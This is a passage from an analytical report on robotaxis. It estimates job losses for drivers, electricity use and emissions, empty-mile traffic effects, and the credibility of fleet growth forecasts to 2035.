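The newer one, Kaplan, Szajnfarber and Helveston (2026), in *A Systems Perspective on AI-Driven Labor Transitions*, compares the tasks in ordinary and driverless taxi services, using government job descriptions, interviews and direct observation. It identifies three ways in which the work changes:

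- **Distributing** splits one person's tasks among several jobs. For example, depot staff take over a driver's cleaning and remote staff take over talking to passengers.
- **Consolidating** combines tasks in one new or larger job, as when a technician looks after a whole fleet of cars that drivers used to maintain separately.
- **Scaffolding** adds jobs that exist only to support the automated system, such as remote assistance.

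The study explains how jobs change but doesn't estimate how many remain. The university's earlier study, *Modeling the operational and labor costs of autonomous robotaxi services* (Kaplan, Nurullaeva and Helveston, 2024), used cost models built from company documents, observations and interviews with 27 experts. It found that replacing traditional taxis with robotaxis would cut frontline jobs by 57% to 76%, and that the remaining jobs would pay more on average.

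Average pay can rise because the lowest-paid jobs disappear, even if no former driver gets a raise. A driver may not have the skills for a technician's job or live near the depot.

The estimate above of a robotaxi ride's costs can be used to check the 57% to 76%. It included $15,000 a year per car for the depot, cleaning and roadside help. If all of that went on wages at $20 an hour, it would pay for about 0.36 of a full-time worker. Remote assistance at Waymo's ratio adds about 0.1. One robotaxi would then support a little under half a job while replacing one to two drivers, a loss of roughly 55% to 75%. The wage and the depot cost are assumptions, but the result is close to the university's.

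| Work | What it involves | Location | Known or estimated size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote assistance | Answering cars' questions and suggesting routes | For Waymo, the Philippines, Arizona and Michigan | About 70 on duty in February 2026, or nearly 300 full-time jobs |
| Depot work | Cleaning, charging, changing tyres, calibrating sensors | In or near the service area | Up to about 0.36 jobs per car, including roadside recovery |
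| Roadside recovery | Reaching stuck cars, shutting doors, waking sleeping passengers | On the streets of the service area | Included above |
| Mapping and testing | Driving sensor-equipped cars before a launch | Each new city | — |

Depot work can be unpleasant. A Waymo depot worker told Reist (2026), in *Cleaning Up Poop*, that staff had found nastier things than human faeces on back seats. Landymore (2026) reports in *Former Lyft Drivers Now Doing Menial Tasks for Their Waymo Overlords* that former Lyft drivers now clean and service Waymo's cars. Drivers can therefore move into depot work, but with less than half a job per car, there can't be room for most of them.

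Companies are also trying to reduce this work. According to 虎嗅网, Pony.ai went from one remote worker for every 20 cars to one for every 30, which removes a third of those jobs for a fleet of the same size. Tesla's Cybercab, a two-seat robotaxi with no steering wheel, has doors that staff can close remotely, so nobody has to drive out when a passenger leaves one open.

Chamber of Progress, an American technology lobby group, expects about 190 jobs for every 1,000 self-driving cars that companies build and put on the road each year, according to 财富中文网 (2026). The group's total is 114,000 jobs, including manufacturing, from nine million cars over 15 years, which is only about 13 jobs for every 1,000 of those cars. Many of the cars would presumably be private and replace no driver, so the estimate is a poor guide to what happens when a robotaxi replaces a taxi.

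### What drivers, companies and governments want

Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, says that robotaxis aren't eliminating jobs and that the company needs people as technicians and operators, according to Burleigh (2026). Waymo does need those workers, but the claim that robotaxis aren't eliminating jobs is hard to reconcile with a service that provides a fifth of a city's rides, unless nearly all of those rides are new. The number of drivers may not have fallen, but many of them probably have less work than they would have had without Waymo.

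Anthony Tan, who runs the Southeast Asian ride-hailing platform Grab, has suggested that drivers could become remote safety operators, label data or maintain the cars by replacing lidars and cameras. Again, there may not be enough of these jobs for all the drivers.

The most specific proposal from American drivers comes from the Atlanta Rideshare Drivers Union, which asked the city council in August 2026 for a fee of $0.50 to $1 on each robotaxi ride to pay for job training and other help. The union also wants to ban robotaxis from picking up passengers at the airport. The council does not appear to have adopted either measure. The union says its members have had lower pay, fewer fares and longer waits since Waymo launched in Atlanta in June 2025, according to Axios' *Atlanta rideshare drivers push back against robotaxis* (2026). It admits that it has no hard data on earnings, only drivers'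 complaints and screenshots (Landymore, *Uber Drivers Say Waymo Robotaxis Are Driving Down Their Pay*, 2026).

Atlanta had a little over 200 Waymo cars in September. If each gave 20 rides a day, the fee would raise between $730,000 and $1.5 million a year. Those cars replace at most 200 to 400 full-time drivers, so the fund would have roughly $2,000 to $7,000 a year for each driver. That could pay for a training course but not replace an income. The fee would add at most about 5% to a $20 fare, so it wouldn't stop Waymo from operating. It is also easier to justify than an airport ban, which would protect drivers by giving passengers fewer choices.

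Other campaigners want the law to require a person in self-driving vehicles. The Teamsters, a large American transport union, backed California bills to require a trained human in heavy self-driving trucks, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed them in 2023 and 2024. In 2025, Boston city councillors proposed a similar rule that would cover robotaxis. Such a rule would save jobs, but it would also bring back the cost of a driver, so few companies would run robotaxis under it.

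Drivers also protested against Waymo in San Francisco in January 2026, calling for tighter regulation. The next month, US senators questioned Waymo's safety chief about the company's use of overseas workers, according to Futurism. That concern is reasonable from a labour point of view, because Waymo replaces local drivers while many of its remote staff work elsewhere.

China's guideline of one remote safety operator for every three cars is a milder version of the human-operator rule. Staffing that ratio day and night takes about 1.4 full-time workers per car, which would preserve most of the jobs that a robotaxi replaces. Pony.ai's ratio of one operator for every 30 cars takes only 0.14 workers per car. The guideline was written for safety, and regulators will face pressure to relax it as the cars improve, so drivers can't count on it to protect jobs.

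For now, Chinese policy does more to protect existing drivers' pay than to prepare them for other work. A 27% cap on platforms' commission took effect in April 2026. Commentators on 虎嗅网 want further measures, including public assessments of how many jobs each robotaxi launch would affect, company-funded retraining, and priority for former drivers in the new jobs. Starting with the assessments would cost the least, since cities already decide how many robotaxis a company may add. They could require each company to report its rides by district and hour, then compare these with drivers' takings before approving more cars.

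## What do robotaxis do to energy use and traffic?

The world's robotaxis use less than a thousandth of the electricity used by electric vehicles, and their effect on emissions is also tiny. Their effect on traffic is easier to see where many of them share the same streets. In California, which publishes the best data, Waymo's cars drove nearly half their miles without a passenger in the third quarter of 2026.

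The IEA follows robotaxis because it tracks how fast transport is moving from oil to electricity. Electric vehicles used around 250 TWh in 2025, about 1% of the world's electricity, and displaced about 1.7 million barrels of oil a day, according to the IEA's *Outlook for electric mobility* (2026). A taxi covers several times the distance of a private car, so replacing a petrol taxi with an electric one saves more oil than replacing a private car. Self-driving cars could also change how much people travel, which would affect energy demand whatever the cars run on.

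### Are all robotaxis electric?

The IEA gives four reasons why robotaxis are battery-electric. Electric cars cost less to run, which matters most for a car that drives all day. They are easier for software to control because they have fewer mechanical parts and newer electronics. They meet cities' emissions standards. Their batteries can also supply steady power to the computers and sensors, which draw from several hundred watts to over 1 kW.

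None of these reasons rules out a hybrid. Waymo used Chrysler Pacifica plug-in hybrids for its first paid rides, in the Phoenix suburbs, and retired them in 2023. Pony.ai's earlier robotaxis included Lexus and Toyota hybrids.

The IEA's claim that all robotaxis are now battery-electric holds for Waymo, at least in California. The state collects figures on electric mileage, according to CPUC's *AV Program Quarterly Reporting*. In Platform Aeronaut's table of the California filings, Waymo's zero-emission miles equal its total miles in every month listed, up to June 2026.

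Pony.ai is the most likely exception for 2025. At the end of September 2025, 294 of its 961 cars were older models, and some of those were probably hybrids. Even if all 294 were hybrids, they would be less than 4% of the IEA's 8,000, so the claim is at worst slightly too broad.

### How much electricity does the fleet use?

A simple formula gives a rough answer:

yearly electricity = cars × (distance × energy per km + hours switched on × computer power)

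Waymo's total driverless mileage rose from 170.7 million miles at the end of 2025 to 200 million in February 2026, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*. At that rate, its roughly 3,000 cars drive about 4 million miles a week, or 110,000 km a year each. Baidu's cars probably drive less, between 54,000 and 90,000 km a year each if the earlier estimate of 150 to 250 km a day is right. Assuming 110,000 km for Waymo's cars and 70,000 km for everyone else's, the average robotaxi drives about 85,000 km a year.

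Waymo's Jaguar has a battery of about 90 kWh and, according to *Stay, Reposition, or Recharge* (2026), a range of roughly 250 miles, so it uses about 0.22 kWh per km. Smaller cars use less, and the middle estimate below assumes 0.2 kWh per km.

| For 8,000 cars | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance per car per year | 60,000 km | 85,000 km | 110,000 km |
| Energy for driving, per km | 0.16 kWh | 0.20 kWh | 0.25 kWh |
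| Computers and sensors | 0.4 kW, 16 hours a day | 1 kW, 16 hours a day | 1.2 kW, 20 hours a day |
| Driving, per year | 77 GWh | 136 GWh | 220 GWh |
| Computing and sensing, per year | 19 GWh | 47 GWh | 70 GWh |
| **Total per year** | **About 95 GWh** | **About 183 GWh** | **About 290 GWh** |

The middle total is about as much electricity as 17,000 American homes use, and equals 0.07% of what all electric vehicles used in 2025. Charging losses would add perhaps a tenth. The estimate leaves out the electricity that data centres use to train the driving software. The companies publish no figures for this.

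Computing and sensing take about a quarter of the electricity in the middle case. A more efficient computer would therefore save a noticeable amount of energy per car and extend the car's range. At 1 kW for 16 hours a day, the equipment uses 16 kWh, or nearly a fifth of the Jaguar's battery.

Each robotaxi uses about 23,000 kWh a year in the middle case, roughly ten times as much as the average electric car. A robotaxi fleet therefore matters more to an electricity company than the same number of average electric cars, especially near a depot. Charging 100 cars at once at 50 kW each takes 5 MW, about as much as 4,000 homes use on average.

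### Do robotaxis reduce emissions?

Waymo says its passengers helped avoid more than 18,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025. That is about 0.01% of the 190 million tonnes that the IEA says all electric vehicles avoided that year.

In its calculation, Waymo assumes that each passenger mile avoided 207 g of exhaust emissions and that the average car carried 1.5 passengers. It counts every ride as replacing a trip that would have burned fuel. It leaves out emissions from power stations, although it has a programme for buying renewable electricity.

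The saving depends on what the robotaxi replaces. The table compares emissions per passenger-carrying mile, including those from the empty miles driven to provide it. The assumptions are that a Waymo uses 0.44 kWh per mile, including power for its computers, that American power stations emit an average of 370 g per kWh, and that 45% of Waymo's miles and 40% of a human ride-hailing driver's are empty.

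| Vehicle | CO₂ per mile with a passenger |
|---|---|
| Ride-hailing car, ordinary petrol (400 g per mile driven) | About 670 g |
| Private petrol car, no empty miles | About 400 g |
| Ride-hailing car, efficient hybrid (180 g per mile driven) | About 300 g |
| Waymo on average American electricity | About 300 g |

Replacing an ordinary petrol car on Uber with an electric robotaxi cuts emissions by more than half. Replacing an efficient hybrid, which many ride-hailing drivers use, saves almost nothing if the robotaxi charges on the average American electricity mix. The savings are larger where electricity is cleaner, as in California, but even there a robotaxi ride that replaces a walk adds emissions.

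### Miles with nobody on board

California divides a robotaxi's mileage into three parts: driving while waiting for a request, driving to a pickup, and driving with a passenger. *Millions of Trips, “Waymo” Empty Miles* (Abdelhalim, 2026) adds up Waymo's reports from August 2023 to December 2025, which cover 86 million miles and nearly 14 million trips. Passengers were on board for about 54% of the distance.

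In the first month, the robotaxis carried a passenger for only 36% of the miles they drove. That share rose as the service grew, and the average empty distance per trip fell from 5.1 miles to 2.8. The improvement then slowed. The table includes figures for later quarters, calculated from Platform Aeronaut's data and Hubbard's analysis.

| Quarter | Total miles in California | Waiting or repositioning | Driving to a pickup | Total empty |
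|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to March 2025 | 11.2 million | 38% | 12% | 50% |
| October to December 2025 | 24.7 million | 31% | 13% | 44% |
| April to June 2026 | 28.1 million | 26% | 15% | 41% |
| July to September 2026 | 33.3 million | 33% | 15% | 48% |

In the latest quarter, Waymo's cars drove 18% further than in the previous quarter but gave 3% fewer rides. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, that Waymo may have been using cars to prepare for new areas, or that the cars may have been badly spread out after a freeway pause that ended in late July. Miles with no ride assigned made up about 70% of the extra driving, which fits all three explanations. If the freeway pause was the main cause, the share of miles with no ride assigned should have fallen again by October. A second freeway pause, in November, will make the next quarter's data harder to interpret.

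Human ride-hailing drivers also have no passengers for about 40% of their miles, by most estimates. Waymo's share was at that level in the spring of 2026 and clearly above it by the autumn.

A report by Hunter College and the campaign group Open Plans applied California's data to New York. It found that a Waymo drives 0.71 empty miles for every mile with a passenger, compared with 0.49 for New York's Uber and Lyft cars, according to *Waymo Cars Mean Way Mo' Traffic* (Kuntzman, 2026). Waymo's rate of empty driving is therefore 45% higher, not 14.8% as Kuntzman writes, which is the increase in total driving for the same passenger mileage. At California's latest empty share, total driving would increase by about 29%.

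The report also projects that 2,000 extra robotaxis would add 293,800 miles of driving a day if no other taxi trips disappeared. The projected service doesn't exist, since Waymo's permit to test in New York expired in March 2026, as Open Plans' *How Would For-Hire Autonomous Vehicles Impact NYC?* notes.

Parking is the main uncertainty. Waymo's cars in California spend about 58% of their empty time parked. The report estimates that if its cars in New York could park for only 25% of their empty time, they would drive another 62,000 miles a day.

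A policy manager at Waymo fairly objected in an opinion piece for Streetsblog USA (2026) that New York is denser than California, so the next passenger would usually be closer. The piece also cites a model, made at Waymo's request by researchers at two University of California campuses, in which parking at the kerb between rides cut empty miles by more than 60%. But Waymo's cars already park much of the time, so the California data presumably include part of that saving.

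The manager also argues that Waymo wants to avoid empty miles because it pays for every one. Ride-hailing platforms leave that cost to their drivers. But charging and maintenance come to only about 15 cents a mile, by the earlier estimates, and a car that keeps moving towards likely customers may earn that back. Waymo also doesn't pay for the delays its cars cause other people. A city fee on empty miles would give it a stronger reason to park its cars, provided the city also sets aside places for them.

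### What would the passenger have done instead?

In the third quarter of 2026, Waymo's cars in California drove an average of 8.2 miles per ride, 4.25 of them with a passenger. How much traffic this added depends on how the passenger would otherwise have travelled.

| Without the robotaxi, the passenger would have... | Miles driven without it | Miles the robotaxi ride adds |
|---|---|---|
| Taken an Uber or Lyft (40% empty) | 7.1 | 1.1 |
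| Driven their own car | 4.25 | 3.9 |
| Taken a bus or train, walked or cycled | 0 | 8.2 |
| Stayed at home | 0 | 8.2 |

Moving one passenger from a bus to a robotaxi removes no traffic, because the bus would have run anyway. The table excludes time spent looking for parking. Including it would slightly reduce the extra miles when a robotaxi replaces a private car.

No published survey appears to show how robotaxi passengers would otherwise have travelled. The closest evidence is a Californian study of rides with human drivers, in which 9,600 people recorded their trips with an app, according to 48 Hills. More than half of their ride-hailing trips either replaced public transport, walking, cycling or carpooling, or created new car travel. Public transport was the option they replaced most often, and 5.8% of the trips would not have happened at all.

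Streetsblog SF (2024) points out that the researchers collected those data in 2018 and 2019, before the pandemic reduced commuting. The results may still be a reasonable guide, because Waymo's fares are now close to Uber's. Much cheaper robotaxis would probably take more passengers from buses.

YipitData's receipts from early Waymo users show that more than half of their Waymo rides did not replace an Uber or Lyft trip. The receipts cover only ride-hailing, so some of those rides may have replaced trips by bus or in the rider's own car. This finding is therefore compatible with the other result, which showed far less new travel. Uber also says its trips increased after Waymo arrived (Streetsblog NYC, 2026), which would mean more ride-hailing traffic overall, though Uber has an interest in telling investors that Waymo isn't taking its customers.

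### What the simulations predict

Predictions for a future with many self-driving cars come mostly from computer models. *Self-driving vehicles could widen access while adding traffic* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that Farah Naz and Stephen Mattingly of the University of Texas at Arlington combined 195 estimates from 26 articles and found an average increase of 5.95% in total driving. *The promise of self-driving cars hits a traffic snag* (Lopez, 2026) gives increases of about 5.3% for shared vehicles and 6.9% for others.

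In *Are We Modeling but Not Measuring VMT for AVs?*, Riggs (2026) objects that most of these studies simulate travel or rely on surveys from before robotaxis existed. Many models assume that people mind a journey less if they don't have to drive, and then find that people travel more. Riggs points instead to Waymo's real data, in which the empty share fell from about 63% to 44%.

Riggs is right that the 5.95% figure is not a measurement, but the share of miles driven empty can't replace it, because a fleet can become more efficient while total traffic grows. A Waymo with no empty miles would still add traffic if its passenger would otherwise have taken the train. The fall in empty mileage had also partly reversed by September 2026. Testing the models properly would require surveying robotaxi passengers about their travel before and after a service opens.

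### Could robotaxis reduce traffic?

Robotaxis could reduce driving if they let households give up a car. People who pay for each ride have a reason to walk or combine errands, whereas car owners have already paid for most of the car and drive whenever it's convenient. It's too early to see this happening. In a survey by the USC Schaeffer Center, only 5% of Los Angeles residents had used a driverless ride-hailing service in the past year, compared with about 28% for Uber and similar services. The IEA doesn't expect effects beyond ride-hailing before 2035, because robotaxis may not become cheap enough to compete with owning a car.

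Shared rides would help more quickly. Two strangers going the same way could travel in one car, roughly halving the traffic for that part of the trip. Waymo's trips in California averaged about 1.4 passengers up to the end of 2025, which Abdelhalim takes as a sign that people rarely share. The average then jumped from 1.26 in March 2026 to 1.56 in April. That is too sudden to be a change in habits, so Waymo probably changed how it counts passengers.

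Charging robotaxis at off-peak hours would reduce strain on the grid but not traffic. Software can schedule charging around electricity prices, grid demand and renewable supply, according to the IEA's *Artificial intelligence and EVs* (2026). A company that owns its whole fleet can do this more easily than thousands of separate drivers, and few people want rides at 4 a.m., so cars can charge then. But a Waymo driving 190 miles a day uses about 84 kWh, nearly the full capacity of its Jaguar's battery, so the busiest cars also have to charge during the day, and each trip to a depot adds miles without passengers.

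### What is visible today?

Robotaxis have no visible effect on national traffic. Waymo's 4 million miles a week are less than 0.01% of American driving, and its share in California is about 0.04%.

People are most likely to notice a difference in San Francisco. Waymo has more than 1,200 cars in the area, and its California cars average about 170 miles a day. If the area's cars did all their driving within the city, it would total about 200,000 miles a day, or roughly 2% of the city's traffic. The net increase must be smaller, because some of those cars replaced Ubers and many also serve the suburbs. An increase of about 1% would be hard to distinguish from normal changes in commuting, though people living on a street where empty Waymos wait could easily notice them.

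## How fast could the fleet grow?

The world will probably have between 12,000 and 15,000 robotaxis at the end of 2026, up from about 8,000 a year earlier. Forecasts for 2035 range from 700,000 to 3.6 million. To reach the lower number, the fleet would have to grow at roughly its 2026 rate for another nine years. Reaching the higher number would also require a much larger taxi market than exists today.

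### Where the forecasts come from

The IEA wrote in May 2026 that "estimates" of the fleet in 2035 range from 700,000 to 3 million vehicles, mostly in 40 to 80 cities. All four numbers come from the work of one consulting firm, BCG, although the wording sounds like a comparison of several forecasts. The IEA links to two publications for them. *Here at Last* (Hagenmaier, Pfaffinger and colleagues, 2026) gave the same fleet range for BCG four months earlier. *Autonomous Vehicles: Timeline and Roadmap Ahead* (2025), a World Economic Forum white paper that BCG helped to write, contains the range of 40 to 80 cities. The IEA's fleet range is therefore not independent support for BCG's.

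BCG's middle scenario has about 1.3 million robotaxis in total, with about 850,000 in China, 350,000 in the United States and 120,000 in Europe. The market research firm Counterpoint Research forecasts 3.6 million by 2035 in *Robotaxis Have Proved They Can Drive. Can They Scale?* (2026), and Malinga reports that Berg Insight, another market research firm, expects 1.53 million by 2036. *Robot on board*, a note from the asset manager Robeco, quotes a BloombergNEF forecast of 18,500 in 2026.

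| Forecaster | Date | Robotaxis | What the number covers | Interest | Growth needed per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEA | May 2026 | 700,000 to 3 million in 2035 | Driverless taxis, not defined further | Public agency, repeating BCG | 56% to 81% |
| BCG | January 2026 | 700,000 to 3 million in 2035 | Robotaxis, without fixed-route vehicles | Sells advice to the industry | 56% to 81% |
| Counterpoint Research | April 2026 | 3.6 million by 2035 | "Global robotaxi fleet", not defined further | Sells market research | 84% |
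| Berg Insight, from Malinga | October 2026 | 1.53 million by 2036 | With or without a safety operator | Sells market research | 64%, from its own count of 6,500 |
| BloombergNEF, from Robeco | January 2026 | 18,500 in 2026 | Robotaxis in service | Sells research to investors and companies | 131% |

Counterpoint and Berg Insight forecast different numbers of cars but almost the same yearly revenue, $168 billion and $159 billion. Counterpoint's forecast works out to about $47,000 per car and Berg Insight's to about $104,000. A Waymo that gives 20 rides a day at $14 to $17 each takes in $102,000 to $124,000 a year, so Berg Insight's forecast implies that the average robotaxi worldwide will earn about as much as a Waymo does now.

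The forecasts work only if fares stay high. If fares fell to the roughly $5.50 a ride that BCG's forecast implies, each of Berg Insight's cars would have to give more than 50 rides a day. Each of Counterpoint's would need about 23, which the busiest cars already manage. Counterpoint's fleet is therefore more believable if robotaxis become cheap, but it would need enough passengers for 3.6 million cars.

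### The growth each forecast needs

The growth rates in the table come from this formula:

yearly growth = (final fleet ÷ starting fleet)^(1 ÷ number of years) − 1

For BCG's lower number, that is (700,000 ÷ 8,000)^(1/10) − 1, or about 56%. Growing at a constant rate, the fleet would pass these milestones:

| End of year | On the way to 700,000 | On the way to 3 million |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 12,500 | 14,500 |
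| 2027 | 20,000 | 26,000 |
| 2030 | 75,000 | 155,000 |
| 2035 | 700,000 | 3 million |

In 2025 the fleet more than doubled, which was faster than either path. Growth in 2026 looks slower. The operators' latest counts and recent pace suggest these totals for the end of the year:

| Operator | Likely fleet, end of 2026 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 4,300 to 5,000 | October count, plus growth at or somewhat above this year's pace |
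| Pony.ai | 3,200 to 3,500 | September count; the company's goal is 3,500 |
| WeRide | 2,400 to 2,700 | October count, plus two months' growth |
| Apollo Go | 1,500 to 2,700 | Range for late 2025, since distance driven shows no clear growth |
| Others | 300 to 800 | Rough allowance |
| **Total** | **11,700 to 14,700** | |

That would be growth of 46% to 84%, a range that includes both paths. BloombergNEF's figure of 18,500 now looks too high. Even if Waymo reached 8,000 cars by New Year and every other operator finished at the top of its range, the total would be about 17,700.

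A steady growth rate also gets harder to sustain because companies have to add more robotaxis each year. They added a little over 4,000 in 2025. In 2035 alone, they would have to add about 250,000 on the lower path and about 1.3 million on the higher path.

The fleet growth BCG describes today is hard to reconcile with its own range. Hagenmaier and colleagues write that after launching in a city, operators add only 250 to 300 cars a year there. One operator adding 300 cars a year in each of 80 cities would put about 216,000 on the road between 2027 and 2035. Reaching 700,000 would take at least three such operators in every city, or much faster growth by each. BCG expects growth to speed up, and in some cities it already has. Waymo's San Francisco fleet has grown by about 400 cars a year since the state allowed paid driverless rides throughout the city in 2023. Its Los Angeles fleet has grown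 by close to 500 a year since the service opened to everyone there in November 2024.

### Can Waymo have 20,000 cars by the end of 2027?

Waymo's plans matter more to the near-term total than any other company's. In October 2026, DiMauro reported that Waymo wanted 20,000 vehicles by the end of 2027, up from 4,000. *Waymo plans to quintuple fleet to 20,000, Semafor reports* (Collins, 2026) also gives a target of 8,000 by the end of 2026. Both targets come from unnamed people familiar with the plans, and Waymo did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions about them. Waymo has not publicly committed to either target.

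| Period | Change in Waymo's fleet | Cars added per month |
|---|---|---|
| February to October 2026 | 3,000 to 4,000 | About 125 |
| Mid-October to December 2026, if on target | 4,000 to 8,000 | About 1,670 |
| 2027, if on target | 8,000 to 20,000 | 1,000 |

To reach 8,000 by the end of 2026, Waymo would have to add cars 13 times as fast as it did earlier in the year. Even starting from 4,500, the top of Herger's range for October, it would have to add them about eight times as fast. That is very unlikely for cars in service, and it would be odd for Waymo to add cars faster in the last ten weeks of 2026 than in 2027. The plan would make more sense if Waymo were counting vans it had bought but not yet fitted with sensors.

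Waymo can afford the vehicles. Another 16,000 would cost $1.1 billion at the IEA's price of $70,000 each, or $2 billion at Morgan Stanley's $125,000. Waymo has just borrowed $5 billion, on top of the $16 billion it raised from investors earlier in the year. The American tariff on Chinese electric cars could add about $600 million if every new vehicle were a Zeekr-built Ojai and the full 100% applied, which would be a large expense but would not stop the plan.

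Waymo has a second supplier. Stumpf reports that Hyundai plans to build "tens of thousands" of Ioniq 5 robotaxis for Waymo. Hyundai makes the Ioniq 5 in Georgia, so these cars would avoid the tariff on Chinese vehicles. Waymo fits its driving system at a plant in Mesa, Arizona, which it runs with the manufacturer Magna. Waymo said in 2025 that the plant could eventually produce tens of thousands of cars a year. Meeting the 2027 target would take about 12,000 to 16,000 new cars, depending on how many Waymo has at the start of the year. That pace is within the plant's planned capacity but far faster than Waymo's fleet has grown so far.

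The new vans seem to be arriving. On 7 October, a blogger counted 102 Ojais and 98 Jaguars at one San Francisco depot, the first time Ojais had been in the majority there (Herger, 2026, *Waymo Depot in San Francisco On 10/07/2026*). One depot is weak evidence about the national fleet, and Ojais that replace ageing Jaguars don't increase the total.

Waymo also needs enough cities to put the cars in. It serves 15 metropolitan areas and is preparing for about a dozen more, according to Herger. If the fleet in each of the 15 grew at BCG's rate, Waymo would have about 9,000 cars at the end of 2027, or about 13,000 if all 27 grew at that rate starting immediately. To reach 20,000 by then, it would have to add around 500 cars a year in each of the 27. That is the Los Angeles rate, but most of the other areas are smaller and some are not yet open.

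A total of 9,000 to 13,000 is therefore a better estimate than 20,000. That would still be impressive growth, and if the other operators expanded their fleets by about half in 2027, the world's fleet would still be on track to reach at least 700,000 in 2035.

The larger target makes commercial sense because it would bring Waymo to BCG's break-even size. BCG expects the industry to take about seven years to cut its costs enough to break even, while Waymo is trying to reach that size in little more than a year. At its February staffing ratio, Waymo would also need about 465 remote workers on duty at a time for 20,000 cars, up from 70 that month.

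Since the plan became public, Waymo has expanded its service areas, as Lambert reported, but lost its freeway service. No newer fleet count appears to have come out.

### Forecasts that failed

Companies and consultants have promised large robotaxi fleets before.

| Forecast | Made in | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Ford: driverless ride-hailing cars in high volume by 2021 | 2016 | Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint self-driving company, Argo AI, in 2022 |
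| Waymo: up to 20,000 Jaguars by about 2022, able to give a million rides a day | 2018 | About 3,500 cars and 71,000 rides a day in June 2026 |
| Tesla: more than a million robotaxis in 2020 | 2019 | None in 2020; first robotaxi rides in 2025, with an employee on board |
| Baidu: Apollo Go in 65 cities by 2025 | 2021 | 26 cities by February 2026, at different stages |

Tesla's forecast was the furthest off, but Elon Musk was roughly right about the number of cars. He was counting cars that customers already owned or would soon buy, and Tesla built its millionth car in March 2020. Tesla planned to turn these cars into robotaxis with a software update, after which their owners could rent them out through its app. The software wasn't ready, so the cars couldn't be used as robotaxis.

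Musk made a similar mistake in July 2025, when he told investors that Tesla would probably offer autonomous rides to half the American population by the end of the year. In December, Tesla had about 30 cars in Austin, with supervisors on board.

In its 2018 forecast, Waymo mistakenly treated the maximum size of an order as its likely fleet size and assumed 50 rides per car per day, two and a half times what its cars average now. Waymo also agreed that year to buy up to 62,000 Chrysler minivans, but never came close to buying that many. An agreement to buy "up to" a certain number of vehicles commits a company to very little, which is a reason to be cautious about Hyundai's tens of thousands.

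All four companies underestimated how long it takes to turn a car that drives well on most days into one that needs no safety driver. A prototype can handle ordinary traffic after a few years. The remaining problems are rare, so a company has to drive many miles to find them, and each new city adds more.

BCG has made optimistic forecasts before. Fortune's *12 million driverless cars to be on the road by 2035* (2015) reported on a BCG study. The 12 million included private cars, so it can't be compared directly with the new range for robotaxis. The article also quoted BCG's Xavier Mosquet, who expected that in 20 years "people will not own cars in large cities". BCG now expects private cars to remain the main choice for trips with several stops, such as taking children to school on the way to work. In the 2025 white paper, the World Economic Forum and BCG acknowledged that earlier predictions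 had tended to be too optimistic.

Short-term targets from companies with cars already on order have a better record. Pony.ai aimed for 1,000 robotaxis by the end of 2025 and had 1,159. It was forecasting its own production over a few months, with a driving system that already worked, which is much easier than predicting when a technology will be finished.

### What limits growth?

The evidence is strongest that approvals limit growth. In 2026, officials or new permit conditions held back services that already had cars and customers, such as those in Wuhan and on California's freeways. In a more recent case, Uber and the British company Wayve have approval for supervised robotaxis in London, but their driverless launch is late because Transport for London has not issued the guidance they need, according to Counterpoint Research. BCG estimates that getting permission to run without a safety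 operator can take about two years.

But a company can apply in many cities at once. Waymo expanded from five metropolitan areas to 15 in less than a year, mostly in states with light rules. Approvals therefore affect where fleets grow more than how large they become, as Phoenix's modest fleet suggests. China's new national standard for testing and type approval of Level 4 vehicles takes effect in July 2027 and should make it clearer how to get a permit.

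The second limit is vehicle supply, which probably explains much of Waymo's slower growth in 2026. In May 2025 the company had about 1,500 cars and planned to add just over 2,000 more Jaguars by the end of 2026. Jaguar had stopped making the model, so Waymo couldn't easily get more. Its fleet reached 3,500 in June 2026, almost exactly the original cars plus the planned additions, and further growth had to come mainly from the Ojai.

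This limit should ease, because Pony.ai's next generation of robotaxis, due in mid-2027, will come off the carmaker's production line complete, whereas the current one needs some work afterwards. A chip shortage is a less obvious risk. Self-driving cars need far more chips than ordinary cars, and the IEA reports that average stocks of memory chips fell from 15 weeks of demand to about three in the year to October 2025, as data centres bought more. A shortage could delay tens of thousands of robotaxis, but carmakers sell tens of millions of cars a year, so a lack of vehicles is unlikely to keep the fleet below 700,000 in 2035.

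Demand has not clearly limited the largest fleets yet, although Waymo's rides in California dipped in the third quarter of 2026 and Dubai's cars have few passengers. In BCG's survey of more than 9,000 people, about 60% of Chinese respondents were open to using robotaxis, compared with 30% to 35% of Americans and Europeans. Such surveys are a weak guide to demand, because many people change their minds after a first ride.

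Over ten years, demand matters more. Three million robotaxis giving 20 rides each a day would provide 60 million daily rides, about twice the current number of ride-hailing orders in China. Even BCG's middle scenario has robotaxis in China providing 17 million rides a day, or 55% of the country's current orders, from a limited number of cities. Fares would have to fall far enough to attract people who now drive, take the bus or stay at home. That is possible if costs drop as BCG expects, but it hasn't happened in any city yet, so the lower half of the range is more likely than the upper half.

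Weather is the limit on growth with the least direct evidence, mainly because companies have avoided the problem by starting in places such as Phoenix, Los Angeles and Guangzhou, where it rarely or never snows. The IEA lists extreme weather, unusual objects and faulty sensors among the rare situations that self-driving software still handles poorly. Snow can hide lane markings and cover sensors, and it changes how long a car takes to stop.

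Ordinary road conditions have been a bigger problem so far, since Waymo lost its freeway service because of construction zones. But Waymo opened in Denver in September 2026 with a few dozen cars, and it plans services in Canada. Suspending rides in Denver for a few snowy days a year would cost Waymo little. A robotaxi that can't drive in snow would be hard to run at a profit in a city where snow is on the ground for three or four months.
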